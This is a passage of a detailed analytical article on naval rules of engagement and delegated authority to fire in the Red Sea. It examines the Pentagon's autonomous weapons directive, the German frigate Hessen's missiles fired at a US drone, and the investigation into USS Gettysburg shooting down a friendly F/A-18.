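Phalanx firing at a missile a mile away fits the exemption closely, as does Aegis firing automatically at a dozen cruise missiles that arrive together. The exemption's reason for letting the machine decide does not apply to a lone drone 30 km away, because the crew has only one target and about eight minutes to launch an interceptor. Regional commanders must also make sure their forces do not use exempt systems outside these limits without specific approval. Under this rule, a captain would find it hard to justify leaving the missiles in automatic mode all day, regardless of what was approaching.

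The exemption removes the senior review but leaves the directive's other requirements in place. The military must test the system realistically and train its operators. The controls must show clearly which actions the system will take and give "transparent feedback on system status". Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

The directive does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised it for leaving unclear both what level of judgement is appropriate and who decides. The vagueness was deliberate, according to a 2016 US statement described in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The right level depends on factors such as the weapon's function, the surroundings and the time available. That flexibility is sensible for a ship's gun, because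 a rule requiring a person to approve every burst would produce the two-second button press described above. But it gives an outsider very little basis for saying that a particular captain left too much to the machine.

The rules may soon change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest available. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, asked Defence Secretary Hegseth in a letter how the new version would prevent autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from hitting US forces. A revised text might still reveal little about a destroyer's settings. The Pentagon has been largely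 unwilling to discuss how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

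## How allied warships held and used the same authority

Allied captains in the Red Sea could also fire during an attack without first asking permission. This authority came from their own governments, and for some it also depended on rules agreed in the European Union, so two frigates a few miles apart could be under different orders. The German frigate Hessen's use of it attracted the most attention, because in February 2024 the ship fired at an American drone after its crew had asked whose it was.

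### What the EU and the German parliament allowed

The EU created its naval mission, Aspides, on 8 February 2024. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2024/583* (2024) allows ships in the mission to act in self-defence against an imminent or ongoing attack on "their own, or third-party, vessels". The decision is public, while the equivalent US orders, which let captains defend foreign merchant ships, are secret. The EU mission's detailed rules of engagement are not public either.

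Governments kept control of the rules of engagement but not of individual shots. The Council approves the rules, and a committee of member states' representatives can amend them. The operation's commander, whose headquarters is in Larissa, Greece, reports to that committee every two months.

The EU's mission, Aspides, is defensive, and its ships may protect others from attack in only part of its area. It does not include strikes on Yemen like those by the US and Britain. In *EUNAVFOR ASPIDES*, the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) promised that any response would be "a consequence of an attack" and would stay within international waters or airspace. That sounds stricter than the decision itself, which also covers imminent attacks, but the difference matters little once a drone is flying towards a ship. The EU extended the mission in 2026 and kept it defensive, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles'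 *Red Sea*.

A German warship also needed its parliament's approval. The government's motion, *Beteiligung bewaffneter deutscher Streitkräfte an der durch die Europäische Union geführten Operation* (Bundestag, 2024), authorised German forces to use military force to carry out the mission, including to protect themselves and other Aspides forces and to defend others under attack (*Nothilfe*). It left the right of individual self-defence unaffected, much as US rules preserve a captain's right to defend the ship.

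The motion also allowed German ships to escort merchant vessels throughout the Aspides area, but the task of protecting them from attack did not extend to the Strait of Hormuz, the Persian Gulf or the northern Gulf of Oman. A frigate escorting a tanker through Hormuz could still defend itself, but whether it could defend the tanker would presumably depend on *Nothilfe* and the unpublished rules.

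The Bundestag approved the mission on 23 February, when Hessen was already on its way. Germany tightened these terms little, if at all, in response to the incident with the American drone. A later motion, put to the Bundestag elected in 2025, has almost the same clause on the use of force.

### What British and French captains decided themselves

Britain does not publish its rules of engagement, but the Royal Navy's *Diamond downs drone number nine in her third action* (2024) shows who decided to fire in one case. On 27 January 2024 the destroyer HMS Diamond detected a drone moving out from land over the Gulf of Aden. A sailor tracked it, and the team judged it a threat. The decision to fire "fell to" the air warfare officer, Lieutenant Commander Lee Funnell, who ordered a Sea Viper missile launch that destroyed the drone. The navy's account mentions the captain, Commander Peter Evans, only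 as praising his team afterwards, though he may well have been in the room.

Diamond's crew also had to decide when to hold fire. The BBC's *On board HMS Diamond as it faces Houthi attacks* reports from the ship on a night when the Houthis fired four anti-ship ballistic missiles. The crew had two minutes from the first warning of a launch to work out whether a missile threatened their ship or nearby vessels. They tracked the first missile and lowered the alert from red to yellow and then to white. None of the four posed a direct threat. Two days later another warning came at 3.20am, and that missile also fell harmlessly into the sea.

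By contrast, on 9 January the Houthis had launched 18 drones in a single attack. Diamond shot down seven, six with missiles and one with a 30 mm gun. The same delegated authority therefore covered rapid firing on one night and watching missiles miss on several others. *Royal Navy warship shoots down Houthi missile* reports that the destroyer shot down its first missile in April.

British ministers, like US officials, described their navy's use of fire as self-defence. In January 2024 the defence secretary told the House of Commons that HMS Diamond's crew were the first in the Royal Navy for 32 years to fire in anger, "or in self-defence, in their case" (Parallel Parliament's *Situation in the Red Sea* (2024)). The ship's main task, however, was to protect merchant vessels.

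The French used the term just as broadly. In December 2023 the frigate Languedoc came to the aid of the tanker Strinda, which was on fire after an attack. The Ministère des Armées' *Interception par la Frégate multi-missions (FREMM) Languedoc en mer Rouge* (2023) says the frigate prevented an attempt to divert the tanker, which USS Mason then escorted away. A speaker in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, said Languedoc had opened fire in "légitime défense". In French law that term covers defending other people as well as oneself, so it fits the rescue of a tanker better than the usual English translation, "self-defence".

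France kept its ships under French command. The frigate Alsace arrived in January 2024, before Aspides existed. *French Frigate Captain Describes Frenetic Red Sea Combat*, from The War Zone, counts its 71-day deployment as part of the EU mission. But when Alsace shot down three ballistic missiles in March, a French admiral responsible for the Indian Ocean had operational command of it, according to Naval News' *French Navy Air Defense FREMM Intercepts 3 Ballistic Missiles* (2024). A French captain unsure about a contact would therefore have consulted a different headquarters from a German captain in the same waters.

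Pascal Forissier, who took the frigate Provence to the Red Sea in November 2024, gave the clearest statement of a French captain's freedom. Critics had complained about firing Aster missiles, which cost one to two million euros each, at cheap drones. Forissier told Duchêne, in *Au cœur de l’action en mer Rouge*, that he would not hesitate to use an Aster instead of a burst from the 76 mm gun if he judged it necessary. He was discussing the choice of weapon, but a captain who can make that choice alone can presumably also decide to fire.

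Forissier also stressed the value of cameras for telling one type of drone from another. The Houthis had put dummies in explosive boats to make them look like fishing boats. After reports from the first ships in the Red Sea, the French navy fitted several others with a better camera system within a few months, so that captains could identify a threat from further away and choose a weapon to match it.

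### Hessen fires at an American drone

Hessen reached the Red Sea on 25 February 2024, according to The Maritime Executive's *German Frigate Joins Fight, Taking Down Houthi Drones* (2024). The next evening its radar detected a drone that gave no IFF reply. About 15 merchant ships were in the area, so the drone could have endangered them even if it was not heading for the frigate.

The crew tried to call the drone and got no answer. They then asked the allies, none of whom claimed it, though accounts of the reply differ. A defence ministry spokesman quoted in B2's *German dumpling in the Red Sea. An American drone targeted* said only that the crew had asked, and B2 inferred that nobody replied. Naval News' *Missile Woes For German Navy Amid Red Sea Operation* reports that liaison staff for Prosperity Guardian confirmed that the drone was not theirs. Naval News later added that a ministry statement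 had confirmed its details, which makes its account more likely.

Hessen's captain ordered the crew to fire, and the ship launched two SM-2 missiles at a US MQ-9 Reaper, a large surveillance drone that can also carry weapons. Both missed, and the drone continued its mission. The War Zone's *German Frigate Mistakenly Fires On MQ-9, Downs Two Houthi Drones*, citing Spiegel, reports that the Reaper was on a separate counter-terrorism mission with its transponder off. The Houthis had already shot down two Reapers by then, which may partly explain why the transponder was off.

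Published dates for the shot range from 24 to 27 February, but the evidence favours Monday the 26th. The earliest date comes from a briefing to the German parliament, quoted in marineforum's *"Hesse" on fire*, and cannot be right if the ship arrived on the 25th. Marineforum itself gives the night of the 25th, but it also dates Hessen's next engagement a day earlier than the EU does. A US defence official told Sprenger, an editor at Defense News, that the shot was fired on the 27th. But Task & Purpose's *German warship accidentally fires at U.S. drone over Red Sea* cites a US official who said it happened on the Monday, the date B2 and The War Zone also give. The 27th probably refers to the following evening, when Hessen shot down two Houthi drones.

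### Why asking did not help

Hessen's crew had more time than a crew facing a missile. Marineforum puts the drone's speed at under 500 km/h and describes it as passing the ship. Even on a direct course at 500 km/h, it would have taken 12 minutes to cover 100 km, or just over three and a half minutes to cover 30 km. The crew used some of that time to ask about the drone, which was friendly, but still fired at it because the people they asked did not know about it.

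Vice Admiral Jan Christian Kaack, the head of the German navy, defended the engagement as "textbook", according to DW's *Red Sea crisis* (2024). B2 quotes him as saying that the crew had also consulted "command" before firing. If so, a superior had a chance to object, and the captain was not simply acting alone on pre-delegated authority. The superior apparently had no better information than the crew.

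Kaack may be right that the crew followed the procedure correctly. The weakness was in the procedure, which treated an aircraft that nobody claimed as hostile. How much a denial is worth depends on how many friendly flights the people answering know about. Let H be the number of hostile drones that could match the contact, F the number of friendly ones, and k the share of those friendly flights that the people answering would recognise. After they reply "not ours":

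chance of hostile = H / (H + F × (1 − k))

Suppose a hostile and a friendly drone were equally likely before the call, so H and F are both 1. The values of k below are invented.

| Share of friendly flights known to those asked (k) | Chance that the drone is hostile after "not ours" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 91% |
| 1 | 100% |

If the allies a crew asks know about every friendly flight, their denial that an aircraft is friendly settles the question. If they know about only half of those flights, a crew that fires after a denial will be wrong one time in three. The crew cannot tell from the answer alone how much the allies know, and Hessen had been in the area for a day. No reply at all would have been even weaker evidence, since an ally might be silent because it had not heard the question.

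The liaison staff's denial was not permission to fire, although Naval News describes it as "approving an engagement". Hessen was a German ship on an EU mission, and there is no obvious reason why a US-led mission's liaison officers could authorise it to fire. They could supply information, but the German captain still made the decision.

Marineforum offers two explanations for why the allies did not recognise the drone. The Americans who answered may not have had a clear picture themselves, or the drone may have been flying for an agency that did not want them to have one. The second explanation is more worrying for a captain, because asking again or asking more people would not have changed the answer. Marineforum adds that in some operations US ships do not share their data-link picture with allies outside the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, which consists of the United States, Britain,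 Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but not Germany.

### Sharing flight information afterwards

The EU's decision of 8 February, 18 days before Hessen fired, allowed Aspides and Prosperity Guardian to share classified information up to EU Secret through their headquarters, once the two sides had agreed arrangements. Marineforum doubted that Aspides could yet coordinate its ships closely, because France, Spain and Italy were still directing theirs from their own capitals, even though the headquarters in Larissa was running.

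The US official told Sprenger that after the incident CENTCOM worked with the EU and Aspides to investigate and to "ensure safe deconfliction of airspace". Deconfliction means keeping forces out of each other's way, for instance by telling them who is flying where. The German ministry's spokesman said that "the weakness was corrected", but he may have meant the fault that made the missiles miss. Neither statement describes a new procedure, so it is unclear what information the missions began to share, or whether it covered flights like this one.

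An exchange between Aspides and Prosperity Guardian alone would not have been enough, because the Reaper belonged to neither. A US headquarters that knew about all American flights could have told the Germans not to shoot at that track without revealing what the aircraft was doing there.

### When the weapons fail

The Reaper survived because Hessen's missiles missed. The German ministry traced the misses to the ship's guidance of the missiles, not to the missiles themselves, and said the crew had quickly found and fixed the problem. Marineforum adds that a missile is less likely to hit a target crossing in front of the ship than one flying straight at it. If the drone had been Houthi, the same fault could have left a merchant ship unprotected.

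On the evening of 27 February, two drones approached from Houthi territory within half an hour. Hessen shot down the first with its 76 mm gun and the second with a short-range missile. According to Marineforum, the crew had probably fired a longer-range missile at the first drone and missed again. If so, the drone came close because that missile failed, not because the crew had become hesitant to fire. Later in the deployment, Hessen also hit ballistic missiles, which its class was not designed to do. Marineforum attributes this to the crew's quick reactions, their departure from traditional doctrine and a great deal of luck.

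The Danish frigate Iver Huitfeldt had a more serious failure in March 2024, while supporting Prosperity Guardian. Its radar and missile systems broke down during a Houthi drone attack, and for half an hour the crew could not fire their Evolved Sea Sparrow missiles, The War Zone reported in its article on Alsace. At top speed, a Samad-3 drone flies 125 km in that time, so the crew could not wait for the missiles to work again, and permission to fire them was of little use. Up to half of the shells from the ship's 76 mm guns also exploded too early and too close to the ship.

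The ship went home, and Denmark removed its chief of defence, General Flemming Lentfer, over the incident and an alleged cover-up. Lentfer, the highest-ranking person to lose a post, was far from the ship and was not the one deciding whether to fire. Governments that delegate that decision still need to know quickly when a ship cannot defend itself, because only they can send a replacement.

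## How USS Gettysburg came to fire on friendly aircraft

Ten months after Hessen's missiles missed a US drone, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2s at jets from its own strike group. The first destroyed an F/A-18F coming in to land on the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, moments after its two crew members ejected. The second narrowly missed another F/A-18. The cruiser's crew had mistaken both jets for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles and had begun to target a third jet.

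Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who had earlier commanded the Eisenhower's strike group, oversaw the Navy's investigation. His report runs to 152 pages, according to Marine Corps Times. The Navy published it on 4 December 2025 with three others from Truman's deployment, and Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) describes it as the most heavily redacted of the four. The public findings establish the order of events fairly well but reveal much less about what people said in Gettysburg's combat information centre. Accounts of those conversations come mainly from a retired cruiser captain whose informants are unnamed.

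### When it happened

Published times for the first shot range from shortly before 2 a.m. to about 3 a.m. The best evidence is the investigators' own timeline, which Marine Corps Times quotes in Zulu time (UTC). It places both launches between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. on 21 December, or 2:25 to 2:26 a.m. on 22 December in Yemen. One pilot wrote that his flight was cleared to return at 2:30 a.m., which can't be exact but is only a few minutes off. The Navy official who first said 3 a.m. was probably rounding, and The War Zone's "shortly before 2 a.m." may be a time conversion error.

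Marine Corps Times gives the hour of earlier events that evening without stating the time zone. In the table, these times are also assumed to be Zulu.

| Event | Zulu time, 21 December | Local time |
|---|---|---|
| Strike aircraft take off for Yemen | About 17:00 | About 20:00 |
| Link 16 fails | About 18:00 | About 21:00 |
| Link 16 returns | Just after 21:00 | Just after midnight |
| Gettysburg fires its first missile | 23:25 | 02:25, 22 December |
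| Gettysburg fires its second missile | 23:26 | 02:26 |

The shots were 92 seconds apart, according to WVTF's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025). This fits the table only if the first missile left in the first half of its minute and the second left in the second half of the next minute.

Truman probably reached the Red Sea on 15 December and Gettysburg on the 18th, although the sources conflict. The Aviationist's *Let's Examine the Pilots' Accounts Emerged After the Friendly Fire Incident* (2024) reports that Truman passed through the Suez Canal on 15 December. That agrees with the investigators' statement, quoted by Fabey in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea*, that the group had been in the Red Sea for about a week. A Navy photograph shows Gettysburg still in the Mediterranean on the 15th, and The War Zone reports that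 the cruiser returned to the Red Sea three days before the shootdown. Marine Corps Times also gives 18 December for Gettysburg, but it says Truman arrived ten days before the shootdown (11 or 12 December) and Gettysburg four days after Truman, which would be 15 or 16 December.

### Seven days out of 45

Gettysburg directed air defence for the whole strike group, but it had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. If it rejoined on 18 December, four of those seven days were probably the last four, which leaves about three days together in the preceding six weeks. Over a longer period, the carrier and the cruiser had been apart for nearly 60% of their time at sea.

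The strike group had not trained together much before that either. The Navy had planned a ten-day group exercise at sea but cut it to two days because the East Coast was short of oilers, the ships that refuel others under way, according to The Aviationist. A strike group official told investigators that they had to tick off each item and "move on to the next thing," and never had time to find out that something didn't work and try it another way.

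This lack of practice matters more for a cruiser than for a destroyer. Gettysburg's watch team had to know how Truman's air wing normally flew home and whom to call on the carrier when a jet did something unexpected. A team that had watched the same squadrons land every night for a month would have been more likely to doubt that the contacts behind the carrier were missiles, though more days together would not have repaired any equipment.

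### Faults the watch did not know about

Early in the deployment, the Navy identified "significant degradation" in the main system Gettysburg used to exchange data with other units, Business Insider reported. The problems affected identification, shared tracking and weapons coordination, among other things.

Several watchstanders told investigators that the ship's IFF often failed, and in different ways. Sometimes the display showed stale replies or no Mode 5 replies at all. At other times the equipment produced spiral tracks or could not match replies to tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability, the network for sharing raw radar measurements.

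Link 16's performance had also been "noticeably degraded" for weeks, and Gettysburg lost the network repeatedly in the days and hours before the shooting. The network had been back for more than two hours when Gettysburg fired, but investigators listed a fault with the aircraft's Link 16 position reports, which may have kept them from reaching the display.

Some sailors on the cruiser therefore knew that a friendly jet might appear without a friendly label. They did not report the faults properly up the chain of command, according to The War Zone, and Marine Corps Times reports that the strike group did essentially nothing about the IFF failures. The watch changed while the jets were returning, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction.

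Some watchstanders had been on duty for more than nine hours, WVTF reported. If they had been on duty that long at the time of the shooting, they came on duty before the strike aircraft took off.

Accounts differ on whether equipment contributed. The Aviationist wrote in 2025 that no mechanical failures did, although the same article describes the IFF malfunction. The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the incident to too little training together and a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and cohesion in the group. It does not mention equipment. But the findings that The War Zone quotes include the "deficient condition" of the IFF and of the Link 16 position reports among the circumstances behind the decision to fire. A Navy officer also told reporters that the IFF software problem was not confined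 to cruisers. The equipment clearly contributed, though a crew that knew about the faults could have worked around them.

### A plan the cruiser did not understand

On the evening of 21 December, CENTCOM sent Air Force and Navy aircraft to bomb a missile store and a command centre in Sanaa. Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the strikes. The carrier's air wing had prepared an air defence brief, but the air and missile defence commander, a role filled by Gettysburg, had not fully approved it, and not every unit had received it. The carrier was therefore not solely responsible for these failures. Before take-off, either ship could have called the other to go through when the jets would leave, how they would return and what to do if the Houthis retaliated.

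Investigators found that some of Gettysburg's watch team did not understand the operation's timing, the likely Houthi response or the plan for the jets' return. The Houthis then responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. Commanders switched some of the strike jets to patrols protecting the ships.

Gettysburg's commanding officer, Captain Justin Hodges, told investigators that this change surprised him and that he called his chain of command to voice concern. The public accounts don't include the answer he got. His concern seems reasonable, because each jet on patrol was another friendly contact in the same sky as the incoming weapons, and it would return at a time that wasn't in the original plan. The call also shows that he knew some time before he fired, possibly hours, that he could no longer rely on the plan to work out where each aircraft was.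 He could have asked Truman for an updated list of everything in the air, but the public accounts don't show whether he did.

In the hours before the shootdown, the strike group destroyed two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and it had reports of more drones in the air. By the time the last jets headed back to the carrier, there seems to have been some confusion on the cruiser about whether the attack was over, and therefore how likely an unknown contact was to be a missile.

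### How the jets dropped out of view

The first jet Gettysburg fired at was carrying fuel for other aircraft. Its pilot described the night in a message to squadron mates, and someone else posted it on social media. The message was unconfirmed at first, but investigators later verified and reprinted such posts.

According to the pilot, the tanker refuelled the strike aircraft, landed, and took off again to support the jets protecting the ships. It then landed again and waited on deck while the strike aircraft came back. After the first of the defending fighters landed, the tanker took off a third time, joined two other fighters in looking for drones, and refuelled both. All three were then cleared to return. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* and The Washington Times both describe the jets as returning from airstrikes in Yemen,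 but an official statement from December 2024 supports the pilot's account. It says the F/A-18F had completed its initial mission and launched again for air defence.

The late take-off may explain why observers on Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. Someone who followed the strike aircraft home and saw the last one land could easily have missed a tanker taking off again. The correct number of aircraft still in the air was available on Truman, because somebody had just cleared three jets to land there. Asking over the voice circuit would have resolved the question in a few seconds. But some communications during the return went unacknowledged, and the carrier and the cruiser gave the aircrews conflicting information.

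In the leaked messages, the tanker's pilot wrote that the jets had orders to stay 15 miles away from the cruiser and the destroyers. The jets could not have landed on Truman while following that order if the second jet's pilot was right that Gettysburg was ten miles behind the carrier. The order may have applied only to the flight back and not to the landing approach. But if Gettysburg's watch knew of the rule and took it literally, a contact within 15 miles would have looked more suspicious than it was.

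Meanwhile, the cruiser was landing an MH-60R Seahawk helicopter. A cruiser shuts down a large part of its main radar during a helicopter landing so that the beam doesn't harm the aircraft, and Gettysburg restored full coverage only shortly before it fired. The E-2D Hawkeye overhead could have tracked the jets during that gap, but it was having trouble with its own radar.

WVTF reports that the cruiser's crew lost track of the fighters as the jets prepared to land. The jets probably reappeared on the display as new contacts, without the history that would have linked them to the carrier, though this is an inference. The crew knew that part of the radar had been off. They could have delayed the helicopter's landing until the jets were down, or checked by voice any contact that appeared just after coverage returned.

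The jets showed up as "unknown", and the combat team concluded that they were anti-ship cruise missiles. No public account gives the height or speed shown on the display, so outsiders cannot judge how closely the contacts resembled missiles. The investigators, quoted in Marine Corps Times, described the crew's "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

### Ninety-two seconds

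The investigators treat the shots as decisions by the captain, Hodges, so automatic mode does not explain them. He did not need permission to fire at what he believed were cruise missiles.

According to the second pilot, the three jets were flying five miles apart with the tanker in front, and were 20 miles from Truman when Gettysburg fired its first missile. If they were approaching from behind the carrier, as jets normally do to land, the tanker was about ten nautical miles, or 18.5 km, from the cruiser. Even if the contact had been a cruise missile flying toward Gettysburg at 280 m/s, the crew could have waited about 40 seconds and still destroyed it 5 km away, or a little over 20 seconds if they wanted time for a second shot. That was enough time to ask Truman whether it had jets on approach.

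There was less time after the launch. An interceptor averaging 680 m/s and a jet flying towards it at 340 knots would meet in about 22 seconds, or somewhat longer if the missile climbed steeply first.

The tanker's crew saw the launch and thought the cruiser was shooting at a drone they had also been looking for. They watched the missile reach the top of its climb and turn towards them. The pilot asked the weapon systems officer behind him, "Are you seeing this?", and the officer said he was watching it. They ejected about three seconds before the missile hit, by the second pilot's estimate. Under his parachute, the pilot heard a loud pop, which he took to be the missile exploding. Rescuers picked up both men, one of whom had minor injuries.

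A Navy helicopter crew saw the missile pass overhead and flash. Their commander told investigators there had been no warning before the shot. The crew might not have been listening to the right circuit, but a general warning that the ship was about to fire would also have given others a chance to object.

The crew of the second jet had refuelled from the tanker shortly before they saw the tanker explode. The second pilot wrote that the two remaining aircraft made mayday calls reporting friendly fire, and that Gettysburg then fired again. His jet had no countermeasures ready because the crew had switched its systems to a safe setting for landing. He dived and used the afterburners to gain speed. The crew thought about ejecting, but the pilot told the weapon systems officer to "give it one more second", and then they saw the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one or two plane lengths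 behind them, close enough to shake the aircraft, and exploded in the water. The crew then landed on Truman.

Accounts differ on why the second missile missed. An Associated Press story carried by Fine Day Radio reports that the ship stopped it shortly before impact, while The Washington Times reports that it deactivated. The aircrew saw its motor go dark, which doesn't rule out a command from the cruiser, because they could not have seen one. Burnout alone is a weak explanation for the miss, since a missile can keep gliding towards its target after its motor burns out. If someone on Gettysburg did stop the missile, that person had probably realised that its target was friendly. It would then be odd for the crew to target a third jet, unless they had already begun to do so.

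CENTCOM's first statement mentioned only the aircraft that was shot down. A Navy official confirmed the second missile after the pilots' messages had spread online. Breaking Defense reported that in early 2025 Admiral Jim Kilby, then the Navy's second most senior officer, told a conference that Gettysburg had fired on "F/A-18s", in the plural. The public learned of the third jet when the investigation was released that December. According to the investigators, the aircrew were upset that nobody was acting to prevent a repeat.

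### Who had signs that the jets were friendly

The investigators concluded that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. Redactions hide much of the detail. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, offered some of it in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, but he wrote in about February 2025, well before the report came out, and relied on unnamed sources. The last column of the table therefore separates his claims from the investigators' findings.

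| Sign that a jet was friendly | Who had it | What became of it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly symbols on a supposed cruise missile | The strike group's military lawyer | Word spread, but nobody ordered a halt | Investigation |
| The words "Stop shooting at us" | People listening to a voice circuit | The same | Investigation |
| Calls to cease fire | Callers whom public accounts do not name | Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear them | Investigation, as reported by The War Zone |
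| A valid IFF reply before the helicopter landing | An operator on Gettysburg | The crew later labelled the jet a missile | Eyer |
| The jet's own radar signals | Another operator on Gettysburg | The operator reported by pushing a button, and the message stuck in the computer | Eyer |
| Knowledge that the jet was coming in to land | People on Truman | One of them said so on the air defence circuit but did not press the point | Eyer |

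The later findings support parts of Eyer's account. He wrote that Mode 5 replies and Link 16 position reports were getting stuck in the ship's software, and the investigators listed faults with both. His story of a woman on Truman who spoke up once and then gave way fits the finding about forceful backup. His claim that the Cooperative Engagement Capability was down that night is less certain, because the watchstanders described IFF replies that failed to match its tracks, which suggests that it worked at least some of the time during the deployment.

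If he is right about the two operators on Gettysburg, the captain was a few metres from people who could have stopped the shot. The second operator could have repeated the report over the headset in two or three seconds, but understandably stayed silent. People who send a report through the system tend to assume it has arrived, particularly if nobody has told them that such messages get stuck.

Eyer also explains why the last technical safeguard may have failed. By his account, the ship automatically sends an IFF challenge before it launches a missile, and cannot fire at an aircraft that gives a valid Mode 5 reply. But if replies were not getting through the ship's software, this final check could have failed for the same reason as the earlier ones. That would also explain how the crew targeted three friendly jets within minutes.

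But he also mentions a report that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16 when the ship engaged it. If so, part of the failure was aboard the jet, and Gettysburg's operators could have found that out only by asking the pilot or someone already talking to him.

### Almost five minutes without a halt order

Gettysburg's captain served under the strike group's admiral, whose battle watch captain followed the fight on his behalf. Under command by negation, either the admiral or the battle watch captain could have overruled the cruiser. The investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement at 02:25. They listed orders he could have used, including "break engage", "hold fire" and "cease fire".

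It would have been very hard to save the first jet with a veto. The missile flew for perhaps 22 seconds, and a veto might take 15. Of the three orders, only "hold fire" would have helped.

The strike group's lawyer saw friendly symbols on the supposed missile at 02:25. Given the 92-second gap, the second launch came in the last half of 02:26, so at least half a minute passed between the lawyer seeing the symbols and that launch, if the recorded times are accurate. Unlike the first shot, the second could still have been stopped by an order not to fire, without destroying a missile in flight. The investigators found that the admiral should have stopped it.

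Mistakenly ordering the ship to stop firing could have let a real cruise missile through, and the group had been shooting down real ones a few hours earlier. That was a good reason to check the track before speaking, but it can't explain a five-minute delay. Marine Corps Times reports that word of possible friendly fire spread during those minutes and nobody gave an order. People on the staff may have been trying to confirm what had happened to the first jet when it was more urgent to work out what Gettysburg would do next, but the redacted text is not enough to establish this.

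The finding about the five minutes concerns the battle watch captain, who acted for the admiral, so it can be reconciled with the second pilot's message. The pilot wrote that the officer guiding aircraft in to land told Truman's captain about the friendly fire, and that the captain immediately ordered all ships to abort any missiles they had launched. The War Zone also mentions calls to cease fire. But Truman's captain commanded the carrier, not the cruiser, and his order could have gone out on a circuit that Gettysburg's watch was not following. The pilot gives no time for the order, which may also have come after the second missile had passed.

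Gettysburg's crew did not fire at the third jet because someone aboard yelled "abort", according to WVTF. Public accounts do not identify the person or what he or she had noticed.

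## Who was held responsible and what was changed

The investigators put most of the blame on Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, but they also faulted his watch team, the admiral's staff and the admiral. The fleet commander who signed off on their report also took some of the blame.

The Navy opened three inquiries immediately after the shootdown, according to its vice chief, Admiral Kilby, in Breaking Defense's *Navy's vice chief speaks out on friendly fire* (2025). The first examined the incident, the second examined the strike group's forces, and in the third the Naval Safety Center collected safety lessons. The report the Navy published in December 2025 appears to come from the inquiry into the incident.

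### How the investigators spread the blame

The investigators found that the decision to fire was wrong given the "totality of information" available to Hodges, and called it "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that people at several levels could have prevented it. The War Zone prints "responsible" instead of "reasonable", but Task & Purpose, The Washington Times and The Aviationist all quote "reasonable", which is almost certainly the original word. It is also the more useful word, because whether a decision was reasonable depends on whether a competent officer could have made it.

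The investigators wrote that earlier actions and decisions, "both in and beyond his control", had constrained Hodges. He had "low situational awareness", they wrote, and his team was unable to help him regain it.

Watchstanders across the strike group were also faulted because they could have prevented the shootdown but failed to give forceful backup "as expected, trained on, and certified", according to Task & Purpose. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* adds that people throughout the chain of command missed warning signs or kept quiet about them, and relied too much on information from the ship's technology.

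A senior Navy official told reporters that fleet commanders certify units to deploy only if they have the people, training and equipment for the mission. Yet the investigators called the watchstanders' proficiency "deficient". Either the certification was too lenient, which would be unsurprising after the Navy cut the group's exercise from ten days to two, or the skills faded during three months in which the cruiser and carrier were often apart. The Navy's briefers leaned towards the second explanation, but if the first is right, some of the blame belongs to people ashore.

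Fatigue may explain part of the silence. The investigators thought "physiological and psychological factors" might have reduced the watch's ability to understand what was happening. That makes the individual sailors easier to forgive, but it also means someone should have expected a tired watch to need more help.

The admiral's narrower failure was not stopping the second shot. Bradley Martin, a retired surface warfare officer, told Task & Purpose that superiors have an obligation to override orders that could be wrong or dangerous. Command by negation depends on that obligation, because a captain who fires without asking relies on a superior to object. In January 2025, Kilby declined to discuss what the strike group's commander did immediately after the shootdown, saying it was too early.

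### What the captain knew, and what he could have found out

"Available" information could mean several things, and how guilty Hodges looks depends largely on which meaning is used. The verdicts in this table are an interpretation of the public evidence, not the investigators' own.

| Standard | What it requires of the captain | First shot | Second shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he believed | To act sensibly on his own picture of the fight | Probably defensible | Doubtful, if word of friendly fire had reached him |
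| What he could have found out in time | To ask obvious questions and allow for known faults as well | Wrong | Wrong |
| What anyone in the strike group knew | To answer even for facts that nobody passed to him | Wrong | Wrong |

The investigators seem to have applied the middle standard, since they wrote that Hodges had "the ability to have understood and mitigated" both the faulty equipment and the watch's poor proficiency. Judging him only on his beliefs would excuse almost any captain whose crew had misinformed him, and would favour captains who asked fewer questions. The strictest standard would hold him responsible for what the admiral's lawyer saw on a different display.

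The rules of engagement are closer to the first standard, since under them US forces must judge a threat from the facts they know at the time. Hodges could therefore have had the authority to fire and still made a bad decision. The published findings fault his judgement, and the press has quoted no finding that he exceeded his authority.

The officer has a good case that it was unfair to hold him responsible, because his equipment and team misled him. The Navy discovered only later that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, so he could hardly have diagnosed it at sea. He could not give his crew more days with the carrier. He had no part in planning the strikes, and had raised concerns when commanders gave the strike jets a new task. The investigators also had the advantage of knowing that the contacts were jets.

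But Hodges did not need to know why the equipment was failing in order to take precautions. The Navy had known since early in the deployment that the ship's data-sharing system was degraded, and Link 16 had failed for hours that evening. A captain who knew this could have told his crew to keep a running count with Truman of the jets in the air, and to make a voice check before firing at anything near the carrier. Neither precaution needs new equipment or much training.

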